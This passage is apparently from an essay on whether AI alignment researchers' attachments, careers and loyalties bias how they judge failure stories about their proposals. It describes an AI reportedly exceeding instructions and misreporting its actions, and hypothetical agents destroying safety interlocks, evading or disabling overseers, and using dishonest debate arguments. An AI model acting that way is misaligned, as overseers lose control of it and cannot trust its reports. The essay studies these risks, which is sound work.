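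A correlation of this kind might not reflect bias. *Allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Leykin and DeRubeis, 2009) pointed out that researchers' allegiance to a therapy may come from having seen it work. Munder and colleagues tested this in a 2012 meta-analysis of 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy, which seem to be about equally effective. If allegiance only tracked effectiveness, it should have predicted nothing there, but it explained 12% of the variation. This is good evidence that allegiance does not only track effectiveness, though it is weakened because the belief that the therapies are equally effective comes from the same body of trials. Researchers may also be better at delivering the therapy they know best, which would make their results accurate for their own clinics.

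Experts hired by one side in a court case show a similar shift. But a researcher running a trial can influence the result in many ways, such as by choosing a weak therapy for comparison or training one group of therapists more carefully. A developer may also have income and promotion at stake. The psychotherapy results are therefore evidence that authors' findings favour their own methods, but much weaker evidence of how an author would judge a failure story written by someone else.

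### Other ways to resist a failure story

Builders can set aside a failure story by assuming it is unlikely, without calling it contrived. A commenter under *My research methodology* described a design for an AI agent with three safety interlocks, which are features that help people keep control of the agent. The design fails in one story, where the agent considers a plan that would destroy the interlocks, but its model of the world wrongly predicts that they will stay intact and that the plan will produce more paperclips than any other, so it goes ahead. The commenter responded by assuming that the risk of this mistake is very low, and thought that alignment researchers were far too reluctant to add such assumptions.

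That may be right, and the commenter suggested simulations and real-life experiments to make the assumption more credible. But the person who chose the assumption needed it for their own design.

A builder can also change the proposal. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) complained that this made Christiano's work hard to criticise. He said that Christiano's answer to an objection would deal with part of it but seem to make other difficulties worse. Yudkowsky could not see any single version of the scheme in which all the answers held. If a proposal leaves many details open, its builder can answer each failure story with whichever details defeat it, and may never notice that the answers conflict.

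### Iterated amplification and the translation example

Yudkowsky was criticising iterated amplification, the same scheme Shah asked Christiano about. It is meant to let people supervise an AI system on tasks too hard for them to judge directly. A person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to copies of an AI assistant. The person and the copies can do more together than one assistant can alone, so developers train a new assistant to imitate the group's answers, then repeat the process with the new assistant. Its proponents hope the system will remain helpful as it becomes more capable, because at every stage it learns from a person working with assistants that were already helpful.

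Translation is a hard case because it is difficult to split up. Suppose the people involved know only one of the two languages. An ordinary machine learning system can learn to translate from a huge body of text by picking up regularities that nobody could list. A group in which each member sees a small piece of the question has no obvious way to reconstruct that knowledge. Developers can let the system learn directly from the text, but they then lose the supervision, and keeping it gives them a worse translator.

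Shah recalled people raising this objection in about 2016. Christiano gave a more general version of it in a 2020 essay. An AI system may learn things that people can't check but that help it make predictions they can check. For example, people can check a prediction of what Alice will say next, but not the system's picture of what Alice is thinking. Shah thought this looked like mostly the same objection in a clearer form, and so asked what had changed to make Christiano start working on a different algorithm.

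Christiano replied in the comments under *My research methodology* that he had probably always been able to tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail. He thought his optimism was what needed explaining. Until mid-2017, he had considered it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without too many big changes. He remembered discussing translation at a workshop, probably in 2016, when he thought the learning itself might happen inside the amplification process, with the group of assistants going through the text and drawing conclusions from it.

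He later saw a problem with this. To justify a translation, the group would need the intermediate results of its learning, such as statistics about each half of the text. These would be too large for the system to memorise and would take too much computation to work out again for every question. By early 2018, he thought the approach needed more fundamental extra ingredients. Even in 2021, he didn't think it was "super obvious" that the original idea couldn't work, or that anyone had written up a very clean argument against it.

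In 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In the comments on the announcement, *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018), a critic argued that iterated amplification could be aligned if it broke tasks into small enough pieces, or could match the best AI systems if it didn't, but could not do both. Christiano replied that he was only trying to compete with a particular set of AI techniques, in which a system learns by trial and error rather than by copying people. He said that learning from people, whose abilities might be mixed up with bad behaviour, was a separate problem, and that he didn't think it was particularly important. He added that most people he had discussed it with hadn't thought of it and were sceptical.

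A suspicious reader can see attachment in this history. Christiano knew of the objection in 2016, and each time it came up he gave an answer that preserved his proposal: the learning could happen inside the process, the problem was out of scope, or the method needed another ingredient. In his 2020 essay, he even wrote that the essay didn't reflect growing pessimism about iterated amplification. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the proposal, asked him why he had written that only a month before publishing a new algorithm.

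Christiano's explanation is that there are no clean lines between "big changes to this algorithm" and "new algorithm". If so, it's hard to say when he should have given up. A counterexample defeats one version of a method, and a theorist who then repairs the method is doing the builder's job. Christiano also told Wei Dai that the 2020 essay covered the same kinds of hard cases as something he had written a year and a half earlier, and was meant to explain them better. He attributed much of the slow change in his views to his move into applied work in 2016, and allowed that people could debate whether that had been reasonable.

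The dates support him to some extent. By his account, he had changed his mind by early 2018 and much of the remaining delay was in writing it up, so he may have resisted for much less than the four years between 2016 and 2020. The objection may also have changed. Another commenter, who had written about translation and iterated amplification in 2016, was unsure how closely that version was related to the 2020 one. The 2018 argument differed from both, since it was partly about people who have a skill but cannot explain it.

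The prize is also some evidence against the suspicion that Christiano's attachment to his proposal biased him. He paid for criticism of his own approach and gave the largest award, $5,000 or half the money, to Wei Dai. Dai's argument used the translation example as an analogy for whether a system could learn to be helpful and to keep its user in control if people taught it only in small pieces. Christiano was treating this extension of the example as out of scope in the comments, but he still rewarded it. However, he judged the contest himself and had warned that he might not be able to defend his decisions.

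None of this rules out attachment. Nearly all the evidence about what Christiano thought in 2016 and 2017 is his own recollection from 2021, and people tend to remember things in ways that favour the conclusions they like. An honest theorist who thought the method very promising could have acted the same way as one who was attached to it. At most, the history shows that a builder can know about a serious objection for a year or more without treating it as a reason to look elsewhere.

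### Defences that failed when other people tested them

In computer security, outsiders have many times tested a method after its authors vouched for it. An image classifier is an AI system that labels pictures, and an attacker can often make it give a wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, usually with tests that seem to show the defence works.

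Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and defeated six completely and one partially. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past all thirteen defences they examined, even though their designers had tried to test them against attacks tailored to them. Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed twelve defences meant to stop people from misusing or hijacking language models.

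An author who wants a defence to work could easily stop testing it too soon. In the card experiments by Dawson and colleagues, people were much better at finding the card that could refute a rule when they wanted the rule to be false. But lack of skill probably explains much of the gap. The seven defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated shared a technical weakness, which suggests that their authors had overlooked the same problem. Breaking defences is also a specialism, and Carlini co-wrote all three of these papers. Tramèr and colleagues devoted much of their paper to explaining how to design a proper test, which would be little help if motivation were the only problem.

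Selection can produce the same pattern even if nobody is biased. Suppose researchers invent a hundred worthless defences and test each one honestly, with tests that catch nine failures out of ten. They publish the ten that pass, and an expert with better tests then defeats all ten. The researchers appear to have fooled themselves, even though their only fault was using imperfect tests.

To separate motive from skill, someone would have to compare how thoroughly the same researchers test their own defences and other people's. The re-testing papers don't do this. They are also more relevant to how authors search for counterexamples than to how they judge them, because the original authors had no successful attack to dismiss. Still, the papers are a strong reason not to rely on an author's failure to find a problem, whatever caused it.

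### HAWK and the effect of a checkable attack

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to be secure against future quantum computers. In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advanced it to the third round of a competition for new standards and encouraged further study of the mathematical problem its security depended on. Two attacks followed within three months.

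The earlier one came on 25 June, when Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, described a method that would quickly recover the secret key if four mathematical assumptions held. They said they had not yet tested the assumptions experimentally and did not claim that HAWK was broken. The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen spent about two days trying to implement the attack with the help of AI models. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) reports that a crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts for a toy version of size 8 and in none of 51 attempts for size 16. If the attack worked as described, doubling the size should have increased the number of attempts needed about eightfold, but a quantity closely tied to that number grew about 360-fold. Saarinen traced the problem to one of the four assumptions and published the analysis on 5 July. Cong Ling, who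 co-wrote the paper on the attack, later acknowledged that the assumption was invalid and said the lesson was that "humans can make mistakes".

The successful attack came on 28 July from two researchers at the AI company Anthropic. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) proved that anyone who can find the shortest vector in certain regular grids of points can recover a HAWK key. The grids have *n*/2 + 1 dimensions, where *n* is the size of the scheme, so the small version HAWK-256 requires only 129. Fewer dimensions make the search far easier. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, the announcement credited the finding to an Anthropic AI model working with little technical guidance from people, and a cryptographer replied within about five hours that the result was correct.

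HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July after confirming that the attack roughly halved the block size an attacker needs, which largely determines how much computing the attack takes (The Hacker News, 2026). They had probably had more than a day to think about the result, since Anthropic's announcement thanked them for helping to verify it.

HAWK's designers could have argued for keeping the scheme. Saarinen notes that the attack still takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the scheme, so they could have proposed larger keys and called this a revision, much as Christiano revised iterated amplification. HAWK would then have lost some of the speed and compactness that made it attractive. After checking the proof, they could no longer deny that the attack worked, but they chose to give up the scheme rather than revise it.

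HAWK's designers did not find the attack themselves, although Saarinen says that most of its ingredients were well known to them. One step is even named after Léo Ducas, whom Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) lists among the designers. Attachment might have kept them from looking hard enough, but reviewers with no stake in HAWK had missed the attack too.

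### Whether checking overcomes attachment

The HAWK case suggests that authors give up an attachment to a proposal once they can check a counterexample themselves. With Classic McEliece, an older encryption scheme, they couldn't, and the outcome was different. A 2026 paper described a way to distinguish the scheme's public keys from random data and sketched how this might lead to decrypting messages, but its authors could not run a complete test on the kind of code the scheme uses. As of August, Saarinen had found neither very convincing evidence that the decryption would work nor clear evidence that it wouldn't, and complained that everyone was already acting as if it worked. As far as Saarinen knew, the scheme's designers had not commented.

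The contrast is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. A proof persuades people whether or not they are attached to what it refutes, so we can't infer from HAWK's quick withdrawal whether its designers were biased. Even an unbiased author should be slower to accept a story that nobody can check, because there is less reason to believe it. A proper test would measure whether the gap between authors' and outsiders' judgments narrows as counterexamples become easier to check.

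Psychotherapy research comes closest to such a test. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (Munder et al., 2011) found that the link between researchers' allegiance and their results was stronger in trials with poorer methods, as one would expect if attachment has the most influence where the rules leave researchers the most freedom. Failure stories also leave researchers a lot of freedom. The translation objection never became a proof or a decisive experiment, so Christiano could reasonably doubt it for longer than HAWK's designers could doubt the attack on their scheme.

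But authors sometimes accept an objection that nobody could have forced on them. Christiano co-invented AI debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Its proponents hope that exposing a lie will be easier than defending one. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano published *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, which describes how this can fail. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate, so the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge where the argument goes wrong. Iterated amplification has an equivalent problem, because someone can split a question into parts, some of which the system cannot answer, and nobody can tell from a few of the parts that the final answer is wrong.

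Barnes and Christiano found the obstacle in trials where people played the debaters, so they had some evidence beyond argument. Finding it themselves may also have made it easier to accept, since people who overvalue what they make might overvalue their own counterexamples too. Even so, they publicised a serious weakness in their own method that they could have dismissed as contrived. Christiano later wrote under *My research methodology* that the problem should have been obvious in advance, but that "there were too many possibly-broken things" to give each one the attention it deserved.

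## Careers and group loyalty

People who did not help invent an alignment proposal can still want it to survive a failure story. Their salary or shares may depend on it, or most of their friends may believe in it. These people far outnumber those who have invented proposals, and they include many of the managers, funders and reviewers who decide which objections need an answer.

### How a job can depend on a failure story

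Suppose a researcher has a six-month grant to test one way of training the reporter in the diamond example, and a breaker describes a human simulator that would defeat it. If the researcher accepts the counterexample, they may have nothing to show the funder when the grant ends. If they decide that gradient descent would never produce such a reporter, they can run the experiments, publish a paper and apply for another grant. Future employers will read the paper but won't know about the failure story its author dismissed. At a company, accepting a failure story may mean delaying a product, which can cost everyone who holds shares.

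Incentives like these can bias people toward finding failure stories less realistic. They can also affect who stays in the field. Suppose half of 100 researchers find a certain failure story realistic. These believers struggle to make progress, and 40% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of the doubters. After three years, about 11 believers and 36 doubters remain. The share who find the story realistic has fallen from 50% to 23%, although nobody has changed their mind.

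In either case, a poll of the field would be a poor guide to whether the failure story is true. But if all that happened is that people left, each remaining researcher's judgment is as good as it ever was, and it would be a mistake to call them biased.

### Wentworth's argument and Kidd's reply

*The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay by the theorist John Wentworth, argues that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, whether or not they matter. Wentworth compares these researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

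Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on the diamond problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends a few months on AI debate and gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that Bob is producing something, but hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely. Wentworth acknowledges that this selection could happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

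Wentworth thinks AI companies select alignment theories that suit their goals. In his example, a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI, but needs a safety strategy, consults two theorists called Eliezer and Paul (the first names of Yudkowsky and Christiano). Eliezer thinks that alignment is very hard and that racing is incompatible with it. Paul's view can be loosely read as sometimes permitting racing. The executive adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than Paul's own. The company can end up with a convenient theory even if neither theorist is biased.

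Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because newcomers also drift towards easy problems. His example is Carol, who is working on the diamond problem when she notices that tampering with the sensors can make a failure undetectable. She briefly wonders whether she could do without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify the switch by saying that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that her work will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the harder problem. Most often, according to Wentworth, she just doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful. This is motivated reasoning, though Carol stops thinking about the failure story before she has to judge whether it is contrived.

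Wentworth offers no data for any of this. He also declines to defend his premise that most of the field's work misses the hard problems, and refers readers to other essays for that argument. Some commenters had seen something similar. One said that people had been more honest five years earlier, when they would openly say that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends. Those people knew why they had chosen the easier work, so they weren't fooling themselves. A junior researcher wrote that they would have stopped chasing papers sooner if they hadn't been living on short grants that required visible progress.

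Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, replied that Wentworth was much too confident that the diamond problem and debate were dead ends. He argued that the objections to them are mostly worst-case arguments, which fall far short of showing that no useful version of either exists. He compared this to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Computer scientists know of no fast method that solves every case, but they have fast methods for some restricted ones. He also pointed to published experiments on debate and on making models more robust, which nobody would have run if they had accepted the theoretical objections as final. In his view, researchers who drop a problem because the theory looks discouraging are the ones flinching, because they avoid the messy work of experiments.

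Kidd and Wentworth apply different standards of plausibility. Kidd hopes for a "hodge-podge" of imperfect methods that works on the systems companies are likely to build, and he doesn't require it to work in every failure scenario. If he is right, Alice gave up too early, but if Wentworth is right, Bob's funders are paying for useless work. Alice's reasons for leaving and Bob's reasons for staying can't tell us whether Kidd or Wentworth is right.

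Wentworth's account of flinching is also hard to test. He says that a person who is argued out of one rationalisation will promptly find another, but someone with several good reasons for their work would also give a second reason when the first failed. Both men have a stake in the dispute. Kidd's programme trains the kind of researcher Wentworth complains about, and Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with the technical background of a physics postdoc, who would be more likely to do the kind of work he values.

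Wentworth blamed the problem largely on student clubs that steer ordinary science undergraduates into alignment. Kidd, who has the better evidence on this point, answered that undergraduates made up only about 20% of the people in roughly the last four rounds of MATS. A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay thought much of what it called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation, but agreed that people at AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. Another critic suspected that alignment researchers had lost about as much by persisting with hard problems that went nowhere.

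### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine has much better data on what happens when research funders profit from a particular answer. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. They found a risk ratio of 1.27, which means that if 50 of every 100 other studies favour the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones do.

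| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |

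The figure for harms is too imprecise to tell us much. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Companies might sponsor trials of products they already have good reason to think will work, which would produce favourable results without bias. The standard checks for bias don't explain the difference, since sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most of them and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment).

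The third row is the most relevant to failure stories because it concerns how authors interpret results they already have. A better product might explain why sponsored studies have better results, but not why their conclusions match those results less often. This finding rests on only six papers, however, and doesn't show whether authors believed their conclusions or were knowingly writing for a sponsor.

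Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Reviews of earlier research are a closer comparison, because the reviewer judges other people's work. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covers reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsors, but four reviews are far too few to estimate the size of the effect.

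Financial interests don't always bias results in the same direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal experiments on statins, a class of cholesterol drug, and found larger benefits in the independent ones. One possible reason is that a company about to spend heavily on human trials would lose money by fooling itself about the animal results. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others, though this difference could be due to chance.

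Cost-effectiveness studies leave more room for judgment, because analysts have to choose many of the numbers. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that every study sponsored by a drug company concluded that the company's statin was good value.

An analyst who worked for a medical device company in the 1990s has described how motivated reasoning affected the work. The company's staff were honest and never applied pressure, and the contract didn't require advance review of publications. But the company paid well and provided good dinners and trips to nice places. About a decade after the work ended, the analyst reread the cost-effectiveness article it had produced and saw that nearly every choice had slightly favoured the device, making the "base case" more like a best case. Peer reviewers hadn't noticed because each estimate was reasonable on its own, and the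 analyst had felt objective at the time.

This is one person's recollection, but it describes a bias that checking each estimate separately would miss. If an analyst multiplies ten numbers and has raised each by 5%, the result is 63% too high. A builder who answers a failure story also makes a series of small judgments, such as how likely training is to find the bad reporter and how likely people are to notice it. Each judgment can be defensible even if they all lean the same way.

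The drug trials are only a rough guide to how large the effect of money would be in alignment. The effect could be larger there, because drug researchers work under rules about how to run and report a trial, and nobody has comparable rules for judging a failure story. It could also be smaller, because many people at AI companies think that a mistake could kill them, while a drug researcher probably won't take the drug.

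### Shares in AI companies

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. Fortune (2026) had reported in September that the listing could value the company at close to $2 trillion and that OpenAI was preparing one too. According to the same report, executives at both companies denied any inherent conflict between making AI safer and making it more capable. That belief suits a company about to sell shares, which is a reason to check it but doesn't make it false.

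Some employees of AI companies have written about how owning shares might affect them. Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI models. He wrote at the time that the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. When a reader asked why he was comfortable accepting shares, he agreed that the conflict of interest was real. Employees who influence the balance between safety and sales lose money if they decide for safety. This might bias their view of the risk, or they might see the risk clearly and still choose the money. He accepted the shares for the time being, partly so he could donate and partly for his own security and his family, and said he might give them up later.

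Carlsmith had published many of his core views before joining, so others can see whether they change. He didn't promise to keep them, because he might learn something. If he becomes more optimistic, it will be hard to tell whether he learned something or his new surroundings affected his judgment.

Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their shares to charity, said the shares had little effect on their decisions. They couldn't recall thinking about the shares' value when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. A reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted this as a risk and said they were surely biased in many other ways, but remained confident that the shares were a tiny part of their bias. The device company's analyst had felt objective too, so this confidence is weak evidence. As the employee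 acknowledged, a pledge to charity doesn't remove the incentive, because a donor also wants the shares to be worth more. Safety organisations that hope for those donations could come to depend on Anthropic's share price without owning any shares.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety after four months, two months before he would have gained the right to his shares, and said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A warning that costs the speaker money is more credible than one that earns it, though Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he worried that companies under pressure to race would later have to cut corners. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes Mrinank Sharma, who had left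 Anthropic's safety team in February, as saying that the team already constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

These resignations show that some people act on their worries despite what they give up by leaving. The resignations also leave the company with fewer worried people, as in the example of the 100 researchers.

A decision at OpenAI in September 2026 is better evidence that financial interest does not always prevail. The company dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done. The researchers may well have held shares, and the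 company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

But OpenAI was responding to behaviour that its staff had observed, which is much harder to dismiss than a story about a future system. Customers also don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so releasing the model could have been bad for business. Safety and profit would conflict much more over a failure like the human simulator, because customers would have nothing to complain about until someone tampered with the sensors.

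### Loyalty to a camp

The Anthropic employee who played down the effect of shares thought social and professional surroundings mattered far more. In their view, even the choice between living in Berkeley and San Francisco probably affected how a person approached these questions ten times as much as shares did.

In his work on political opinion, Kahan offers an explanation he calls identity-protective cognition. One voter's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but the voter can lose friends by expressing the wrong one. People therefore have more to gain from agreeing with their group than from being right, and they evaluate evidence accordingly, usually without realising it. Alignment researchers are in a partly similar position. One researcher's verdict on a failure story will rarely decide whether an AI system is safe, but colleagues may react to it the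 same day. However, being right is a researcher's job, so researchers probably want to be accurate more than most voters do.

Loyalty can also affect whom people regard as an expert. In a 2011 experiment, Kahan and two colleagues described fictional scientists with excellent credentials and varied the position each took on questions such as climate change. People were much more likely to accept a scientist as an expert if the scientist took the position common in their own group. This could be partly reasonable, since someone with good evidence for a claim has some grounds to doubt an expert who denies it. But if alignment researchers behave the same way, pessimists will find a failure story more credible when it comes from another pessimist, and optimists will be quicker to accept another optimist's answer to it.

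Some insiders have described such loyalties. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" at Anthropic, which helped people justify pushing ahead. A researcher once funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are among the most pessimistic in the field, said the institute had suffered from being something of an echo chamber. The researcher thought its pessimism had also put outsiders off, because they could reason that if the institute was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong.

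### Christiano and Alfour

On 11 December 2022, Christiano had a text chat with Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, about why Alfour was so pessimistic. Much of it concerned a simple scheme in which one AI system, the planner, proposes plans and another, the supervisor, helps people judge them. Developers train the planner to propose plans that people rate highly after consulting the supervisor.

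Alfour described how this scheme could fail. The supervisor learns to judge plans covering up to a day, and the planner learns not to propose bad ones. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that would be disastrous in the long run, and the people and the supervisor approve it. Christiano replied that all the "magic" was in the step where the planner improves. He asked what would let the planner think years ahead without also helping the supervisor.

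Alfour suggested that the planner might pick up new methods by trying things on the internet. Christiano replied that the supervisor would be part of the same model and would learn from the same experience. Alfour then argued that, over time, more of the thinking could take place in a larger system made up of the planner, its tools and its surroundings, so knowing what the planner itself believed would matter less. Christiano agreed that such a system could in principle disempower everyone even if no part of the AI model represented that fact, and that the methods he favoured wouldn't help much. But he expected the problem to become severe only once AI systems were better at dealing with it than people are.

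Christiano and Alfour switched roles when Christiano described how things might go well. Christiano expected AI companies to spend 5% to 50% of their total investment on alignment, while Alfour expected 1% to 5%. Christiano also thought that in a typical bad scenario companies would delay development by one or two years. He thought they would find some laboratory demonstrations convincing, such as one in which an AI system behaves well until it is clever enough to disable a deliberately weak overseer. Alfour thought people would say that a laboratory system didn't count, and that a real one wouldn't try anything until it was likely to succeed.

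Christiano asked Alfour to supply a mechanism, much as he had asked of Shah's general template. This may seem like a double standard, because a year earlier he had written that a failure story is plausible until proven implausible, but he applied the two standards to different tasks. A theorist looking for a better algorithm can treat an unlikely story as a counterexample, while someone estimating how likely a disaster is has to ask how likely each step is. Alfour gave no detailed account of why companies would ignore a demonstration. OpenAI's decision to drop one release in 2026 is some evidence for Christiano's view that companies respond to test results, but it is much less than the delay of a year or more that he had predicted.

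Misunderstanding is a simpler explanation than group loyalty for much of the disagreement in the transcript, though loyalty could have made each man slower to accept the other's scenario. Christiano began by saying that he didn't really know why Alfour was pessimistic and was guessing that his reasons were the same as other pessimists'. Near the end, he was still unsure whether Alfour's objection was the one Yudkowsky and Soares make. Alfour thought it was different, because they worried more about improvements in hardware, but he admitted that he understood their view poorly. He had also misunderstood how the supervisor would learn. Christiano and Alfour spent most of the conversation working out what the other meant, and they ran out of time soon after finding their main disagreement.

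### What researchers think their colleagues believe

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers surveyed by the company AE Studio generally didn't think that current research was on track to solve alignment or that it covered the plausible approaches well. They were very accurate at predicting how promising the community as a whole would rate different lines of research.

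The first result counts against the idea that career incentives have persuaded most researchers that their field is doing well, although people can doubt the field and still overrate their own part of it. The second suggests that the camps aren't completely cut off from each other. But predicting the average opinion is easier than understanding why an opponent holds a particular view, as the conversation between Christiano and Alfour shows.

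The respondents were less accurate about their colleagues' views on at least one sensitive question. They thought alignment research was unlikely to speed up the development of more capable AI by much, but expected their colleagues to be more worried about this than they themselves were. People who overestimate how much their colleagues disagree with them may keep quiet, which makes the mistake harder to correct.

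A researcher who had taken part in other surveys described a related pressure. In 2020, they felt uneasy about giving their real probabilities because doing so could make them or the community look weird, but they gave them anyway. After two later conversations, they noticed that they had unintentionally given lower probabilities than usual for very powerful AI arriving within ten years.

### Shared teachers and shared evidence

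Camps can form without any loyalty. People who trained with the same mentors have read the same papers and learned the same examples, so they tend to find the same failure stories realistic. People who trained elsewhere start from different experience. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) supports this kind of explanation. It reports a survey of AI experts in which many who were highly skilled in machine learning had had little exposure to AI safety. Such experts may find a failure story far-fetched because they have never heard the argument for it, not because they have a motive to reject it.

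But people partly choose what they read. An optimist may avoid pessimists' essays because they are unpleasant, and someone who wants a job at an AI company may look for a mentor who works at one. The experiment that assigned people to teams at random shows that loyalty can affect judgment, but not how much of the disagreement between real camps it explains. A better test would show alignment researchers the same failure story under different authors' names. If their judgments varied with the name, the experimenters would still need to rule out that the researchers had good reasons to trust one author more.

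Even if loyalty plays no part, agreement within a camp is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten researchers think a failure story is contrived because the same mentor taught them so, they provide little more evidence than the mentor alone. Wentworth would like physicists who enter alignment to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they don't pick up its habits. If those physicists then agreed that the field was ignoring the hard problems, their agreement would have the same weakness.

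## The critic's reasons to find a flaw

Breakers have careers and loyalties too, and a builder who is tired of failure stories may suspect that breakers want to find them. The suspicion rests on an argument much like the one against authors:

1. A breaker's reputation depends on finding flaws.
2. One accepted failure story is enough to reject a proposal.
3. A breaker who raises a bad objection loses little.
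4. Therefore, breakers will call too many failure stories realistic.

The first premise fits people who only criticise, but many breakers are also builders. Christiano spends much of his time looking for reasons his own group's plans will fail, and he would surely get more credit for a plan that survived than for another counterexample. People may also stop listening to a breaker who objects to everything. And someone who thinks AI could kill them has a strong reason to hope that a proposal works, though they may have other wishes that conflict with that hope. A person who has spent ten years predicting that such proposals will fail would be embarrassed by one that succeeded, even if they were also glad of it.

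The second premise holds under the worst-case standard but not under the typical-case standard, where a story of failure has to be likely. Even under the worst-case standard, rejection is seldom final, because the builder can revise the proposal. But the standard gives breakers many chances, because one story that people accept counts against the proposal no matter how many others they dismiss.

The truth of the third premise depends on whether anyone can check the objection. Ten days after Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues published their attack on HAWK, Saarinen published an analysis showing that one of the attack's assumptions failed. Nobody can test a story about an AI system that doesn't exist yet this way, so a breaker could be wrong about one for years without consequences.

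Even if all three premises are true, "too many" has to be measured against how many proposals deserve to be rejected, and that may be most of them. A high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence of bias. A critic can also have a good record without judging carefully. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen of the defences they examined, so a critic who declared all thirteen broken without testing any would have been right every time.

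### Rewards for harshness

In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile had participants read excerpts from real book reviews and rate the reviewers. Participants thought negative reviewers were more intelligent, competent and expert than positive reviewers, though less likeable. This was true even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful. Adam Grant's book *Give and Take* puts the difference at 14% for intelligence and 16% for literary expertise.

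Amabile's experiment shows that harshness can earn a reward, but not that reviewers become harsher to get it. She linked the result to a tendency of intellectually insecure people to be more critical, perhaps to look clever. Her participants judged strangers from a short excerpt, whereas alignment researchers can read the proposal and check whether the criticism is sound. A critic who has to work with the proposer next year may also care about being likeable.

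Scientists who repeat other people's experiments are also critics, and they have a lot of freedom in how they do it. In 2011, Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that people were more likely to vote if asked about "being a voter" instead of about "voting". In one experiment with 88 Californians, turnout was 96% with the first wording and 82% with the second. Another team later reported that it could not reproduce the effect. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, used data from this dispute to argue that the effect was real. They said that ordinary choices about how to design a replication and analyse the results could hide a real effect, and that announcing the plan in advance didn't adequately solve the problem.

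A breaker has similar freedom when choosing a test case. But Bryan was defending his own finding, and reanalysing data also involves choices. It was also reasonable to doubt that changing a few words could raise turnout by 14 points. The paper is evidence that a critic's choices can produce a false failure, but it doesn't establish that these critics wanted one.

### Paid reports to the curl project

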